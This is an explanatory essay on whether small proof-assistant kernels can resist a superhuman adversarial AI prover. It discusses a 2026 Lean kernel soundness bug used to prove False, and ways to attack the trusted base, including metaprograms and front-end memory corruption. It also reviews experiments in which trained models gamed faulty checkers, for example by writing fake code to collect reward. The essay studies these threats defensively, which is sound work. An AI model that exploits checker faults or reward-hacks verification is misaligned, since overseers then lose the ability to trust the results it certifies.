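# Whether a small trusted proof kernel can withstand a superhuman adversarial prover

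## How a proof kernel works and what an adversary would attack

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking that every step follows from the rules of a logic. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and engineers use them to prove that software or hardware meets its specification. Most of a proof assistant is complicated code that helps people find and write proofs. A much smaller program inside it, the kernel, checks each proof step, and a statement counts as a theorem only if the kernel accepts its proof. If the kernel works, nobody needs to trust whoever produced the proof.

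This arrangement goes back to around 1970, when the provers were people and fairly simple search programs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and a printed version would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That confidence rests on kernels, so it matters how a kernel holds up when the prover is far more capable than any person and will use whatever gets a proof accepted.

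### One proof, from text to verdict

Lewis (2023), in *Data structures and processes of a proof assistant*, a set of lecture notes, gives a Lean proof short enough to follow all the way through:

```
theorem a_silly_theorem : True :=
  And.left (And.intro (by simp) trivial)
```

The first line names the theorem and states it as `True`, the proposition that holds trivially. The second line is the proof. `And.intro` combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B", and `And.left` takes a proof of "A and B" and returns the proof of A. So the second line proves "True and True" and then keeps the left half. One of the two inputs to `And.intro`, `trivial`, is a ready-made proof of `True`. The other, `by simp`, is an instruction to run a tactic, which is a program that looks for a proof.

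The front end first processes this text in the stages described in the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, macro expansion rewrites abbreviations into more basic syntax, and the elaborator translates the result into Lean's core language, filling in everything the user left out. In this example, the elaborator determines that `And.intro` is joining `True` with `True`, runs `simp`, and replaces that instruction with the proof `simp` found. The result is a single explicit expression, called a term, which doesn't contain the tactic.

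The kernel then receives the name, the statement and the term. In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by computing the term's type and comparing it with the statement. Here it works from the inside out. It computes that both arguments to `And.intro` have type `True`, that the result has type "True and True", and that applying `And.left` to that result gives a term of type `True`. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

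Lewis defines a tactic that cheats, called `remove_goals`, which empties the list of goals left to prove. The front end then has nothing left to do, but there is still no finished term of the right type, which the kernel needs before it will accept a proof.

Lean can also write the term to a file, along with every definition and theorem it uses. This file is a certificate, a complete formal proof stored as data, which a checker can verify without running any of the prover's code. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the documentation of a small teaching prover, points out that a data structure labelled "proof of an implication" proves nothing until the checker has matched it, node by node, against the rules.

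### One kernel rule, and what happens without it

Lean's kernel has rules for functions, for definitions, for types that users define by listing their constructors, and for a few other things. The rule for applying a function is the easiest to see. As the chapter *Type Inference* of an online guide to Lean's kernel sets it out, the kernel finds the type of an expression `f a` like this:

1. Compute the type of `f`. It must have the form A → B; otherwise stop with an error.
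2. Compute the type of `a` and check that it equals A; otherwise stop with an error.
3. Return B, after substituting `a` into it if B mentions the argument.

If the function that doubles a natural number is applied to 10, step 2 checks that 10 is a natural number. Lean also writes "A implies B" as A → B, so the same three steps are the logical rule for inferring B from "A implies B" and A.

Without step 2, the kernel would accept a proof of a contradiction. The function `fun h : False => h` takes a proof of `False`, the proposition that never holds, and returns it. The function is valid, since its type is `False → False` and `False` does imply `False`. Suppose it is applied to `trivial`, the proof of `True`. A correct kernel stops at step 2, because `True` is not `False`. The damaged kernel goes on to step 3 and returns `False` as the type of the whole expression, which then counts as a proof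 of `False`. Lean's library contains a function, `False.elim`, that converts a proof of `False` into a proof of anything, so this one missing comparison would let the kernel certify both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation.

For this reason, people usually define a checker's soundness in terms of `False`. In Lewis's version, no well-typed declaration has type `False` as long as nobody has declared new axioms. A soundness bug is a fault that breaks this or, more generally, lets a checker accept a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms. An attacker can hide the contradiction deep inside a long proof of whichever theorem they want, and the final statement will look normal, so they have no reason to submit `False` itself.

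Lean's kernel was missing a check of this kind until July 2026. The check concerned types whose definition mentions the type itself inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each carry a list of trees. To process such a definition, the kernel replaced the inner occurrence with an auxiliary type and checked that instead. As Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains, the kernel never type-checked an argument that did not appear in the auxiliary type. An attacker could put a malformed term there, one that reads a field of one data structure from a value of an unrelated structure, and use it to prove `False` without any extra axiom. Ramana Kumar discovered the bug. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the fix, a malicious program inside a proof file could use the bug to get `False` "or any other theorem" past the kernel, even if the user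 had followed Lean's strictest procedure for untrusted proofs.

### Two ways to isolate a kernel

Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, note that no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof (provability is undecidable), but a simple program can decide whether a given text proves a given statement. That program only has to confirm that each step obeys one of a small number of rules, so it can stay small even when the proof runs to megabytes. They credit the point to Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built the first system for checking proofs by computer, and use the term "de Bruijn criterion" for the requirement that a small program can check proofs independently. Sceptics who absolutely distrust a supplied proof can inspect that program or write their own. Someone who writes their own then has to trust only that checker and the logic, as Paulson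 (2022) notes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*.

The criterion requires the system to write out the whole proof, which took a lot of memory by the standards of the early 1970s. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* recounts that Robin Milner's first proof checker, at Stanford, kept running out of memory. In its successor at Edinburgh, Milner stored only the theorems and discarded their proofs. To guarantee that every stored theorem had a proof, he made "theorem" a data type in the programming language ML and hid its constructor from users. The only operations that return a theorem are the axioms and the inference rules. One rule, for example, might take the theorems "A implies B" and A and return the theorem B. Users can write any search program on top of these operations, but ML's type system rejects any program that constructs a theorem in another way. This design is called the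 LCF architecture, after Milner's system, and HOL and Isabelle descend from it.

Paulson insists that LCF systems do not meet the de Bruijn criterion and instead earn trust in a different way. An LCF system does not record the proof steps it performs, so it leaves no certificate for a second program to check. A sceptic has to trust that particular run of the kernel, the machine it ran on, and ML's type system. Lean and Rocq build explicit proof terms, which serve as certificates that a sceptic can check elsewhere. Neither design guarantees soundness. Peano Lab's documentation notes that a wrong inference function makes an LCF kernel unsound, just as a wrong checking function does for a kernel that checks proof terms. Against an adversary, though, a certificate has a practical advantage because the recipient can check it on a computer where the prover's code has never run.

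### A prover that optimizes for acceptance

Computer security researchers considered hostile provers long before AI systems wrote proofs. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) is about proof-carrying code, in which a supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient trusts neither the supplier nor the program. The recipient fixes the logic and the statement to be proved, and the adversary supplies only the proof. The trusted base was under 2,700 lines of code, of which 1,865 defined the logic and what safe execution means on a particular processor.

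An adversarial prover here means a system that searches for any input the checker accepts, whether or not the theorem is true. It needs no ill will. It may simply earn a reward whenever the checker accepts, or try candidates until one passes. A valid proof and an exploit of a soundness bug both count as success, and which one the search reaches first depends on which is easier to find. If the theorem is false, only an exploit can succeed.

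The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes a similar distinction between honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. An honest mistake triggers a kernel bug only by accident, whereas an adversarial prover keeps searching until it finds one. A correct proof of a badly chosen statement is a different failure, and even a perfect kernel would accept it.

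### The layers an attack could reach

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted theorem to be trustworthy. It includes more than the kernel, and an adversarial prover may attack any part of it.

**The logic.** A kernel can implement its rules perfectly and still accept a contradiction if the rules allow one. Gordon reports that HOL's first rules for definitions seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that they were unsound. The rules mishandled statements whose truth depends on a type. For example, "all elements of type α are equal" is true if α has one element and false if it has two. HOL let a user define a constant c as an abbreviation for such a statement even though c did not mention α. A one-element type then gave c = true, and a two-element type gave c = false. A side condition on definitions fixed the rule,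 and Andrew Pitts later wrote informal proofs that the repaired rules could not introduce a contradiction. An adversary could also attack through axioms, which a kernel accepts without proof. A Lean user can print the axioms behind a theorem and check that the list contains nothing beyond the three standard ones.

**The kernel's code.** The missing check of July 2026 was an error in the code, since the logic on paper required the check. Peano Lab's checker for basic arithmetic has 234 lines, but a kernel for research mathematics needs much more code. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the guide that contains the function rule above, also lists code for comparing expressions after computation, processing user-defined types, and handling numbers and text quickly.

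**The software and hardware beneath.** The kernel needs a compiler or interpreter, an operating system and a processor. The guide's chapter *Trust* adds that fast arithmetic usually means relying on somebody else's library for large numbers. Peano Lab is written in Python, which lets a programmer redefine what "equal" means for a new kind of object, so a forged piece of proof could compare as equal to any formula. Peano Lab's checker therefore accepts only objects of exactly the expected kinds. Lean users can add the whole compiler to the trusted base by letting compiled code do a calculation inside a proof. Lean records this as an additional axiom. External checkers, the separately written kernels that recheck exported certificates, cannot verify such proofs because they have no access to the compiler.

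In principle, the front end around the kernel needs no trust, since everything it produces has to pass the kernel. *Trust* limits this to proofs that the user exports and checks separately. Otherwise the front end runs alongside the kernel and can do damage. In *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a thread on Rocq's forum, one participant pointed out that Rocq's front end and kernel share memory, so a sufficiently strange expression can make the front end misbehave and overwrite the kernel's memory. Another participant expected Rocq's separate checker to be safe from this, but the first was less sure, because the checker shares a lot of code with the front end.

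A Lean proof file may contain metaprograms, code that runs during checking and can do anything an ordinary program can, including adding theorems to Lean's records without checking them or tampering with the user's computer. Lean's tool for checking such files is comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports the certificate. Outside the sandbox, it then replays the certificate through the kernel and compares the theorem with the trusted statement. The comparison matters because the front end also controls what people see. *Adversarial inputs*, another chapter of the guide, mentions lookalike characters that could hide a changed definition from a human reader.

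The checks on the Riemann Hypothesis proof illustrate how much of this a careful recipient can cover. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs them individually. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a doctored library. Lean's kernel accepted every module on replay, and nanoda, an external checker written in Rust, accepted the full certificate in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities then used two separate tools, one of them comparator, to confirm that the theorem was Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis.

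### Three senses of "withstand"

Whether a kernel can withstand a superhuman prover depends on which of three things one means.

In the strictest sense, a kernel withstands an adversarial prover if, for every possible input it accepts, the statement follows from the axioms. *Adversarial inputs* describes a correct checker in these terms. The prover's ability then makes no difference, because there is no false proof to find. This property is very hard to establish. Years of failed attacks do not prove it, though accepting a single bad certificate would refute it, and a proof about the kernel's code alone does not cover the compiler or the processor.

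A weaker meaning is that some false proofs would be accepted, but nobody can feasibly find one. An encryption key is secure in roughly this sense, and such security depends on who is attacking and when. A more capable system might need only a week of searching to find a fault that people missed in ten years of use. The effort an attack takes also differs from layer to layer.

The third possibility is that the prover finds a false proof and something else catches it before anyone relies on the result. The kernel has already failed in this case, and the protection comes from another check, perhaps a second kernel or a person who notices that the theorem cannot be right. The Lean bug of July 2026 shows how the three possibilities differ. The kernel had failed in the first sense for as long as the fault existed, and it failed in the second when Kumar found the exploit. Nanoda did not have the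 same fault, so a user who ran both checkers would have caught a proof that relied on this bug alone. However, Kumar also showed that one file could exploit both this bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

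## The argument that a small kernel is enough

People who defend small kernels usually mean "withstand" in the strictest sense, that there is no false proof the kernel would accept, so no prover can find one. Their argument starts from the difference between checking a proof and finding one.

### From easy checking to a guarantee

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. There are 2^n possible files of n bits, and a prover searching blindly might have to try a large share of them, while a checker reads only one. The Riemann Hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge announced the proof. Nanoda's 28-minute check of the certificate ran on 80 threads, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, so it used at most about 37 hours of processor time.

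Checking a proof also takes less ingenuity than finding one, which matters more for trust than speed does. Appel and colleagues call theorem provers "often large and ugly" and attribute this to the results of Gödel and Turing, which imply that no prover of fixed size is general enough, though a programmer can always add another feature that lets it prove more. A checker's rules stay the same, so the program that checks a student's exercise can also check a proof from a system far more capable than any person. A more capable prover therefore does not require a more capable kernel.

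An easy check can still be slow, though. A short Lean or Rocq certificate can require the kernel to carry out an enormous calculation, so a hostile prover could submit one that takes years to check. This would waste the recipient's time, but the kernel does not accept a proof until the check finishes.

The next step is that the verdict depends only on the statement and the certificate. The checker is a function V(s, c) that takes a statement s and a certificate c and returns "accept" or "reject", so the prover's intelligence can affect the verdict only through the choice of c. Human referees get tired, and they can be swayed by an author's reputation or a persuasive explanation, neither of which is an input to the kernel. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*,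 recounts that the referees worked on it for five years, found no error, and ended up exhausted and "99% certain".

Now suppose the kernel is sound:

for every s and every c, if V(s, c) = accept, then s follows from the axioms.

Therefore, if s does not follow from the axioms, the kernel accepts no certificate c for it. Because the condition covers every c, a superhuman prover cannot get s accepted, even if it tries 10^20 certificates and learns from every rejection.

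This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the premise that the kernel is right on every input, including inputs that no person would write and that years of ordinary use have therefore never tested. The kernel's size is not part of the argument, so a million-line kernel without a soundness bug would be safer than a 200-line kernel with one.

Size matters because a smaller kernel gives people more reason to believe the premise. Henk Barendregt's original wording of the de Bruijn criterion, reproduced in *On Kernel Size* (2023), requires a checker simple enough that people can verify it "by hand". A machine-checked proof of correctness is also more feasible for a small program. Appel and colleagues went further than most by avoiding libraries and keeping their checker small enough for a person to examine in machine language, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

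### Can people use up the bugs?

In March 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, made a less demanding version of the argument, which allows the kernel to have bugs. He argued that a 5,000-line program has only finitely many bugs and that people fix each one they find, so eventually none are left. On this view, strong provers may even help, provided that whoever finds an exploit reports it.

A fixed program has a finite number of bugs, but kernels change, and changes can add bugs. A clean record for one version therefore does not carry over to the next. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of the system, during its entire release history. Mario Carneiro had also proved Lean's logic consistent, assuming that standard set theory with certain very large infinite sets is consistent. For Lean 4, the developers kept the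 C++ kernel and, for speed, added arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types (the self-containing types behind the July 2026 bug) and a built-in way of reading fields from data structures. These additions introduced some soundness bugs.

De Moura sounded less hopeful after the Lean bug of July 2026. "This is going to keep happening," he commented, according to Openwall (2026), a computer security site, adding that AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. The notes for Lean's next release listed further kernel soundness fixes. This is consistent with the March claim, since a finite supply of bugs can take a long time to run out. Until it does, the claim offers limited comfort, because an adversarial prover needs only one of the remaining bugs and has no reason to report it.

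### What fewer lines buy

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a kernel's small size protects it. Suppose soundness bugs occur independently at a constant rate of d per line. The number of bugs in a kernel of L lines then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = d × L, and the chance that the kernel has none is e^(−λ).

| Assumed bugs per 1,000 lines | Expected bugs in 500 lines | Chance of none | Expected bugs in 5,000 lines | Chance of none |
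|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 85% | 1.7 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 10 | under 0.01% | 100 | effectively zero |

All four densities are assumptions, not measurements of proof kernels. The lowest assumes very careful work. The figure of 0.33 per 1,000 lines, or one bug per 3,000, is the rate of security-relevant bugs that Appel and colleagues quote for the first web browsers that ran Java programs. The comparison is somewhat relevant because those browsers had to check untrusted code before running it, but they were large commercial products written hurriedly compared with a proof kernel. *On Kernel Size* uses 20 per 1,000 lines, which it calls an informal figure among programmers. At that rate, even a 283-line kernel would have 5.7 expected bugs and about a 0.3% chance of having none.

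The figure of 20 is almost certainly too high for this purpose because it covers bugs of every kind. Many bugs make a checker crash or reject a valid proof without letting a false theorem through. Nobody knows what fraction of the rest an adversary could exploit.

*On Kernel Size* concludes that a program of up to about 441 lines is a candidate for being bug-free, but its test is very lenient. A program passes as long as zero bugs is within three standard deviations of the expected number. At 441 lines the expected number is 8.8, and in the Poisson model the chance of zero is around 1 in 7,000. At the same bug density, a kernel would have to be under three lines long to have a 95% chance of having no bugs.

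In the model, a tenfold cut in lines helps exactly as much as a tenfold cut in density. Nobody knows the density, and the values in the table span a factor of ten even without the row for 20, so this uncertainty matters as much as a tenfold difference in kernel size. If careful authors achieve 0.1 per 1,000 lines, going from 5,000 lines to 500 turns a moderately good bet into a very good one. If they achieve 1, the smaller kernel only gets to 61%. Adams reports that virtually all theorem provers, including HOL Light, have been unsound in some earlier version. HOL Light has one of the smallest kernels in wide use, so its case counts against the most optimistic row, though one case can't settle the density.

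The same model can also express de Moura's claim. If a search finds each bug with probability p, and every fix is clean, the expected number left is λ(1 − p). For 5,000 lines at the lowest density, λ = 0.5, and a search that finds 80% of bugs lowers the expected number to 0.1 and raises the chance of none from 61% to 90%. But p depends on who is searching and on the kind of bug, which a single value for all bugs hides. Twenty years of human use might find nearly all the bugs that people stumble on and almost none of those that need a bizarre input, which are the ones a stronger prover would look for.

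Line count is also a poor measure of how hard code is to write correctly. Appel and colleagues call it "crude" but use it because they think a crude measure is better than none. A programmer is much more likely to make a mistake in ten lines that rewrite a type definition than in ten lines that compare two numbers.

### What real kernels have to check

HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines in one file, as a commenter on Hacker News points out. Its logic has simple types, a short list of inference rules, and rules for introducing new constants and types. The kernel does almost no evaluation. It can apply a function by substituting the argument into the function's body, but code outside the kernel has to direct any other calculation step by step through the inference rules.

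Metamath, a system for proofs in set theory and other logics, requires even less. Its verifiers substitute expressions for variables, compare the results symbol by symbol, and enforce restrictions on which variables must stay distinct. Some are only a few hundred lines long. The axioms of the logic are in the database the verifier reads, not in the verifier itself, so a recipient has to trust those axioms too. Recursion is an ordinary definition built from sets, and the verifier has no special rule for it.

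A Lean kernel has to handle much more. The Lean project's description of evmlean, a kernel that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, lists families of inductive types, groups of types that refer to one another, nested types, reading fields from structures, quotients (types that treat certain different values as equal), and literal numbers and text. Evmlean is 61.6 kilobytes when deployed, more than Ethereum currently allows for a single program. It passed all twelve of the project's fixed tests, ten of which were adversarial inputs that a kernel must reject. Chris Bailey's nanoda has to implement the same rules. The official kernel fills a directory of C++ files. HOL Light's kernel is a tenth the size of de Moura's 5,000 lines.

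Rocq's kernel does similar work and must also check that recursive functions terminate. Without this check, a user could define f(n) = f(n) + 1, a function that calls itself forever. If the kernel accepted that equation as true, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give the contradiction 0 = 1.

Inductive types need a separate check. Suppose a type `Bad` has one constructor, `mk`, which takes a function from `Bad` to `False`. Define a function `g` that takes any value `mk f` and returns `f` applied to that same value. Then `g` has type `Bad → False`, so `mk g` has type `Bad`, and applying `g` to it gives a proof of `False`. Lean and Rocq prevent this with a rule called strict positivity, which forbids a type from appearing in the input type of a function that one of its own constructors takes. Each kernel has to apply the rule correctly to every definition a prover can produce, however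 deeply the forbidden occurrence is nested inside other types.

### What belongs in the kernel

In late July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and replaces N by 3N + 1 when it is odd. The proof used the fault in Lean's treatment of nested types. Lawrence Paulson responded with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He said he did not want to gloat, since Isabelle, which he helped create, has had soundness bugs too, but he objected to the design. According to a quotation in the Hacker News discussion, he wrote that only the logics that keep proofs as objects seem to need to put everything into the kernel.

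In *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson recalls that researchers added inductive definitions to an earlier logic, the calculus of constructions, to produce the formalism that Rocq and Lean essentially use today. Isabelle/HOL also offers inductive types and recursive functions, but it builds them outside the kernel. To introduce a type of trees, a program picks out a suitable subset of an existing type and proves that the subset is not empty. The kernel then admits the subset as a new type, and the program proves the principles of induction and recursion for trees as theorems. If the program has a bug, one of these proofs fails and the user sees an error message.

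Lean has tried both arrangements. In *kernel extension* (Breitner, 2024), a discussion among people who work on Lean, Arthur Adjedj recalled that Lean 3 translated mutual and nested types into simpler ones before passing them to its kernel. Carneiro described the old translation as "both buggy and incomplete". Yet *Lean4Lean* records no soundness bug in that kernel. This is what we would expect from Paulson's argument, because a buggy translation outside the kernel can deprive users of a feature but can't make a false theorem pass. This evidence is limited, because nobody was aiming strong AI systems at Lean 3 while people still used it.

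Lean 4's kernel does the translation itself. It creates the auxiliary types that Kumar's exploit relied on, checks them, and then rewrites the results in terms of the original types. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in *nested inductives in the kernel* (2024) that he had thought the front end did this work until he read the kernel's source. If someone that close to the project can be unsure what the kernel does, it is hard to see how sceptical outsiders would verify it by hand.

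Adjedj called inductive types the most complex part of the kernel. Breitner wrote in October 2024 that if he had to bet on where a programming oversight would make the kernel unsound, this area would be high on his list. Twenty-one months later Kumar's proof exploited a fault there, according to de Moura's account of the bug, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Poisson model assumes the same density of bugs on every line, so it doesn't account for the fact that people who knew the code could say where it was dangerous.

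Carneiro said he would love to see nested types removed from the kernel. Breitner had sketched a way to do most of this, in which the front end would build the auxiliary types and the kernel would check only that the original types can safely replace them. Carneiro objected that adding computation rules afterward could make evaluation run forever. Adjedj thought speed was the main reason Lean had given up the old translation.

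### Proofs that compute

Speed is also one of the arguments for larger kernels. Suppose `double` is defined by two equations, double(0) = 0 and double(n + 1) = double(n) + 2, and the goal is to prove that double(10) = 20. Lean's kernel can evaluate the left side, get 20, and accept the equation in a single step. In HOL Light the two equations are theorems, and a program outside the kernel has to apply them eleven times, with a kernel inference for each use and more for the additions. The difference hardly matters for double(10), but it does matter for a proof that checks millions of cases.

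Flyspeck, Hales's project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, shows both what a simple kernel can handle and where it becomes slow. By Adams's figures, the main text required about 1.3 billion primitive inferences in HOL Light. The main text and a large set of linear inequalities together ran in around five hours on one processor. A commenter on Hacker News who had worked on the linear inequalities cites them as a sign that a plain LCF kernel can be fast enough. The non-linear inequalities, of which there were about 23,000, took much longer, at roughly 5,000 hours of processing in some 600 parallel sessions.

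Flyspeck did some of its computation outside the kernel. A program generated from an Isabelle proof produced the list of graphs that the argument needed, and the results of the 600 sessions entered the final session as an assumption, after a routine had checked that the sessions were compatible. This kept the kernel small, but a sceptic also had to trust the program and the routine. Georges Gonthier's 2005 Coq proof of the Four-Colour Theorem instead ran its case-checking program inside the kernel.

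In a 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, Andrej Bauer made a philosophical argument that computation is fundamental and needs no justification in terms of deduction steps. Even the most traditional logic relies on substitution, which is already computation. This is a reasonable objection to the view that evaluation has no place in a kernel. But an evaluator for every recursive type a user might define takes far more code than substitution, and an adversary will look for mistakes in that code.

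Many users of Rocq and Lean also want their proofs to contain programs they can run, often the ones they are verifying. One participant in the discussion of Paulson's post said this is why those kernels include recursion and inductive types. Another doubted that anybody seriously obtains programs from proof objects, and noted that Isabelle can export a program from its definitions without keeping proofs. The need for executable programs is therefore a weaker reason for a large kernel than the need for fast checking.

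Anyone facing an adversarial prover wants a certificate to check on a separate machine, but if the kernel can't compute, the certificate has to include every calculation in full. Appel and colleagues faced a related choice. A completely explicit proof in their format could be exponentially larger than one that left out what the checker could reconstruct, but reconstruction would have made the checker more complex. They accepted larger proofs and limited the growth by storing each repeated part only once. Their proofs were about the safety of single programs, and the same choice would be a much greater burden for a proof of 17 million lines.

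A participant in the Hacker News discussion proposed a compromise in which developers begin with a kernel that has a very simple logic and add a fast evaluator only after proving it correct. The simple kernel would check that proof, so users would get speed without having to trust the evaluator's design. The proof would have to cover the code that actually runs, though, since that is where the Lean bug of July 2026 was.

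## The argument that any checker fails under enough optimization

The case for small kernels depends on the kernel being right on every input. Sceptics argue that a prover optimized to get proofs accepted will search for the inputs the kernel gets wrong. GasStationManager (2025) warned in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on Lean's forum, that if a proof checker has a flaw, AI models in training will find it "with sufficient exploration" and use it to collect reward. A stronger version of the argument holds that every checker has some flaw, so every checker fails once the prover is capable enough.

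### Goodhart's law and its variants

Both versions draw on Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In each, someone cares about a goal G but can only act on a measure M. For a proof checker, G is whether the certificate really proves the statement, and M is whether the kernel accepts it.

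In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise. For example, a university that selects the students with the highest exam scores selects for luck as well as ability. This variant hardly applies to a kernel, which should return the same verdict every time it checks the same certificate.

The extremal variant fits much better. In this variant, M tracks G over the observed range, but optimization pushes beyond it. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that gives false readings once the wind exceeds its design limit. People have run Lean's kernel on a huge number of ordinary proofs, but the exploit of July 2026 used a malformed term that nobody writing mathematics would produce. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about AI agents, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply.

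Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure M directly. A teacher who alters grades raises M without teaching anyone anything. A prover would do the same if it overwrote the kernel's memory so that the kernel output "accept" regardless of what the certificate contained. This can happen even if M was accurate beforehand, as the grades may have been.

Finally, in the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goal exploits the measure by any of these routes. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly invented story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A developer who rewards a prover for accepted proofs creates a similar incentive, because an exploit gets the same reward as a valid proof.

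A faulty kernel is therefore a Goodhart target in the extremal and adversarial senses, and the machine around it is a target in the causal sense. But Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that goal and measure unavoidably diverge is about an "inexact metric". If a kernel accepts only valid proofs, a prover that works within its rules has no gap to exploit.

### Gradual and sudden failure

Much of the evidence for Goodhart's law in AI comes from reward models, which are neural networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model optimizes against one. Human judgements were expensive, so a large reward model took the place of people, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. In the simplest experiment, the language model wrote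 n answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. The true score, according to the large model, followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

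*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes similar experiments with newer models and finds that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log N, K), where N is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and K, which corresponds to d², is the amount of optimization. Once K passes log N, more optimization doesn't help and may do harm. More data raises this ceiling very slowly, since doubling it requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

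With a reward model, a developer can measure the decline on a sample and stop optimizing near the peak. A kernel would fail without that warning, because every accepted proof is valid until the prover finds an exploit, and afterwards the prover can get any statement accepted. Gao and colleagues cautioned against extending their curves to cases like this because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that stronger ones might bring abrupt changes.

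An experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, comes closer to a kernel's situation. They trained small language models on arithmetic problems with a checker that returned only yes or no, and planted faults in it. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. Accepting every answer that contained a particular word did more damage. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct working, and their accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When it was "python", they wrote fake code that output an arbitrary number, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Such a collapse can happen even if the checker makes very few errors at the start of training.

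*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. By that standard a soundness bug is the worst kind of error, because it works every time. But a kernel exploit may be harder to find than the planted triggers, which were ordinary words that a model might write by chance, because it can be a long and exact construction.

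A developer also cannot tell from the checker's own records whether it has accepted wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) compares a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The checker returns the same verdicts in both, so the training records look the same, and no monitor that uses only those records can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires information about correctness from outside the checker.

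To help expose faults in the checker, GasStationManager suggested adding statements known to be false to the training set, or a statement together with its negation. If the checker accepts a "proof" of a false statement, or of both a statement and its negation, either the checker has a fault or the axioms contradict each other. The machine-learning researcher Jason Rute replied that a model may not try to prove something obviously false. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model they catch this way, they may end up with models that cheat but avoid the traps.

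### How long a search takes

Suppose each attempt hits a fault with probability q, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Attempts | Chance of success if q is one in a million | Chance of success if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0 |

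A fault that looks negligible to a human user, who might submit a few thousand proofs in a lifetime, is almost certain to come up for a system that makes ten million attempts.

Nobody knows in advance whether q is zero, so the overall chance of a successful attack is f × [1 − (1 − q)^n], where f is the probability that the kernel has a fault. As the number of attempts grows, this approaches f, not 1. In the earlier Poisson model, a 5,000-line kernel with 0.1 soundness bugs per 1,000 lines has a 39% chance of containing at least one, so even an unlimited search has a 39% chance of success. For a 500-line kernel with the same bug density, the limit is 5%.

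Every *faulty* checker does fail under enough optimization. A certificate that exploits the fault is a finite file, so a prover that tries all files in order of length will eventually reach it. But if the shortest such file is 125 bytes long, the prover may have to try about 10^301 files, which no physical computer could do. A capable prover is dangerous because it can greatly narrow the search by reading the kernel's source code, identifying the rules most likely to contain a mistake, and learning from each rejection.

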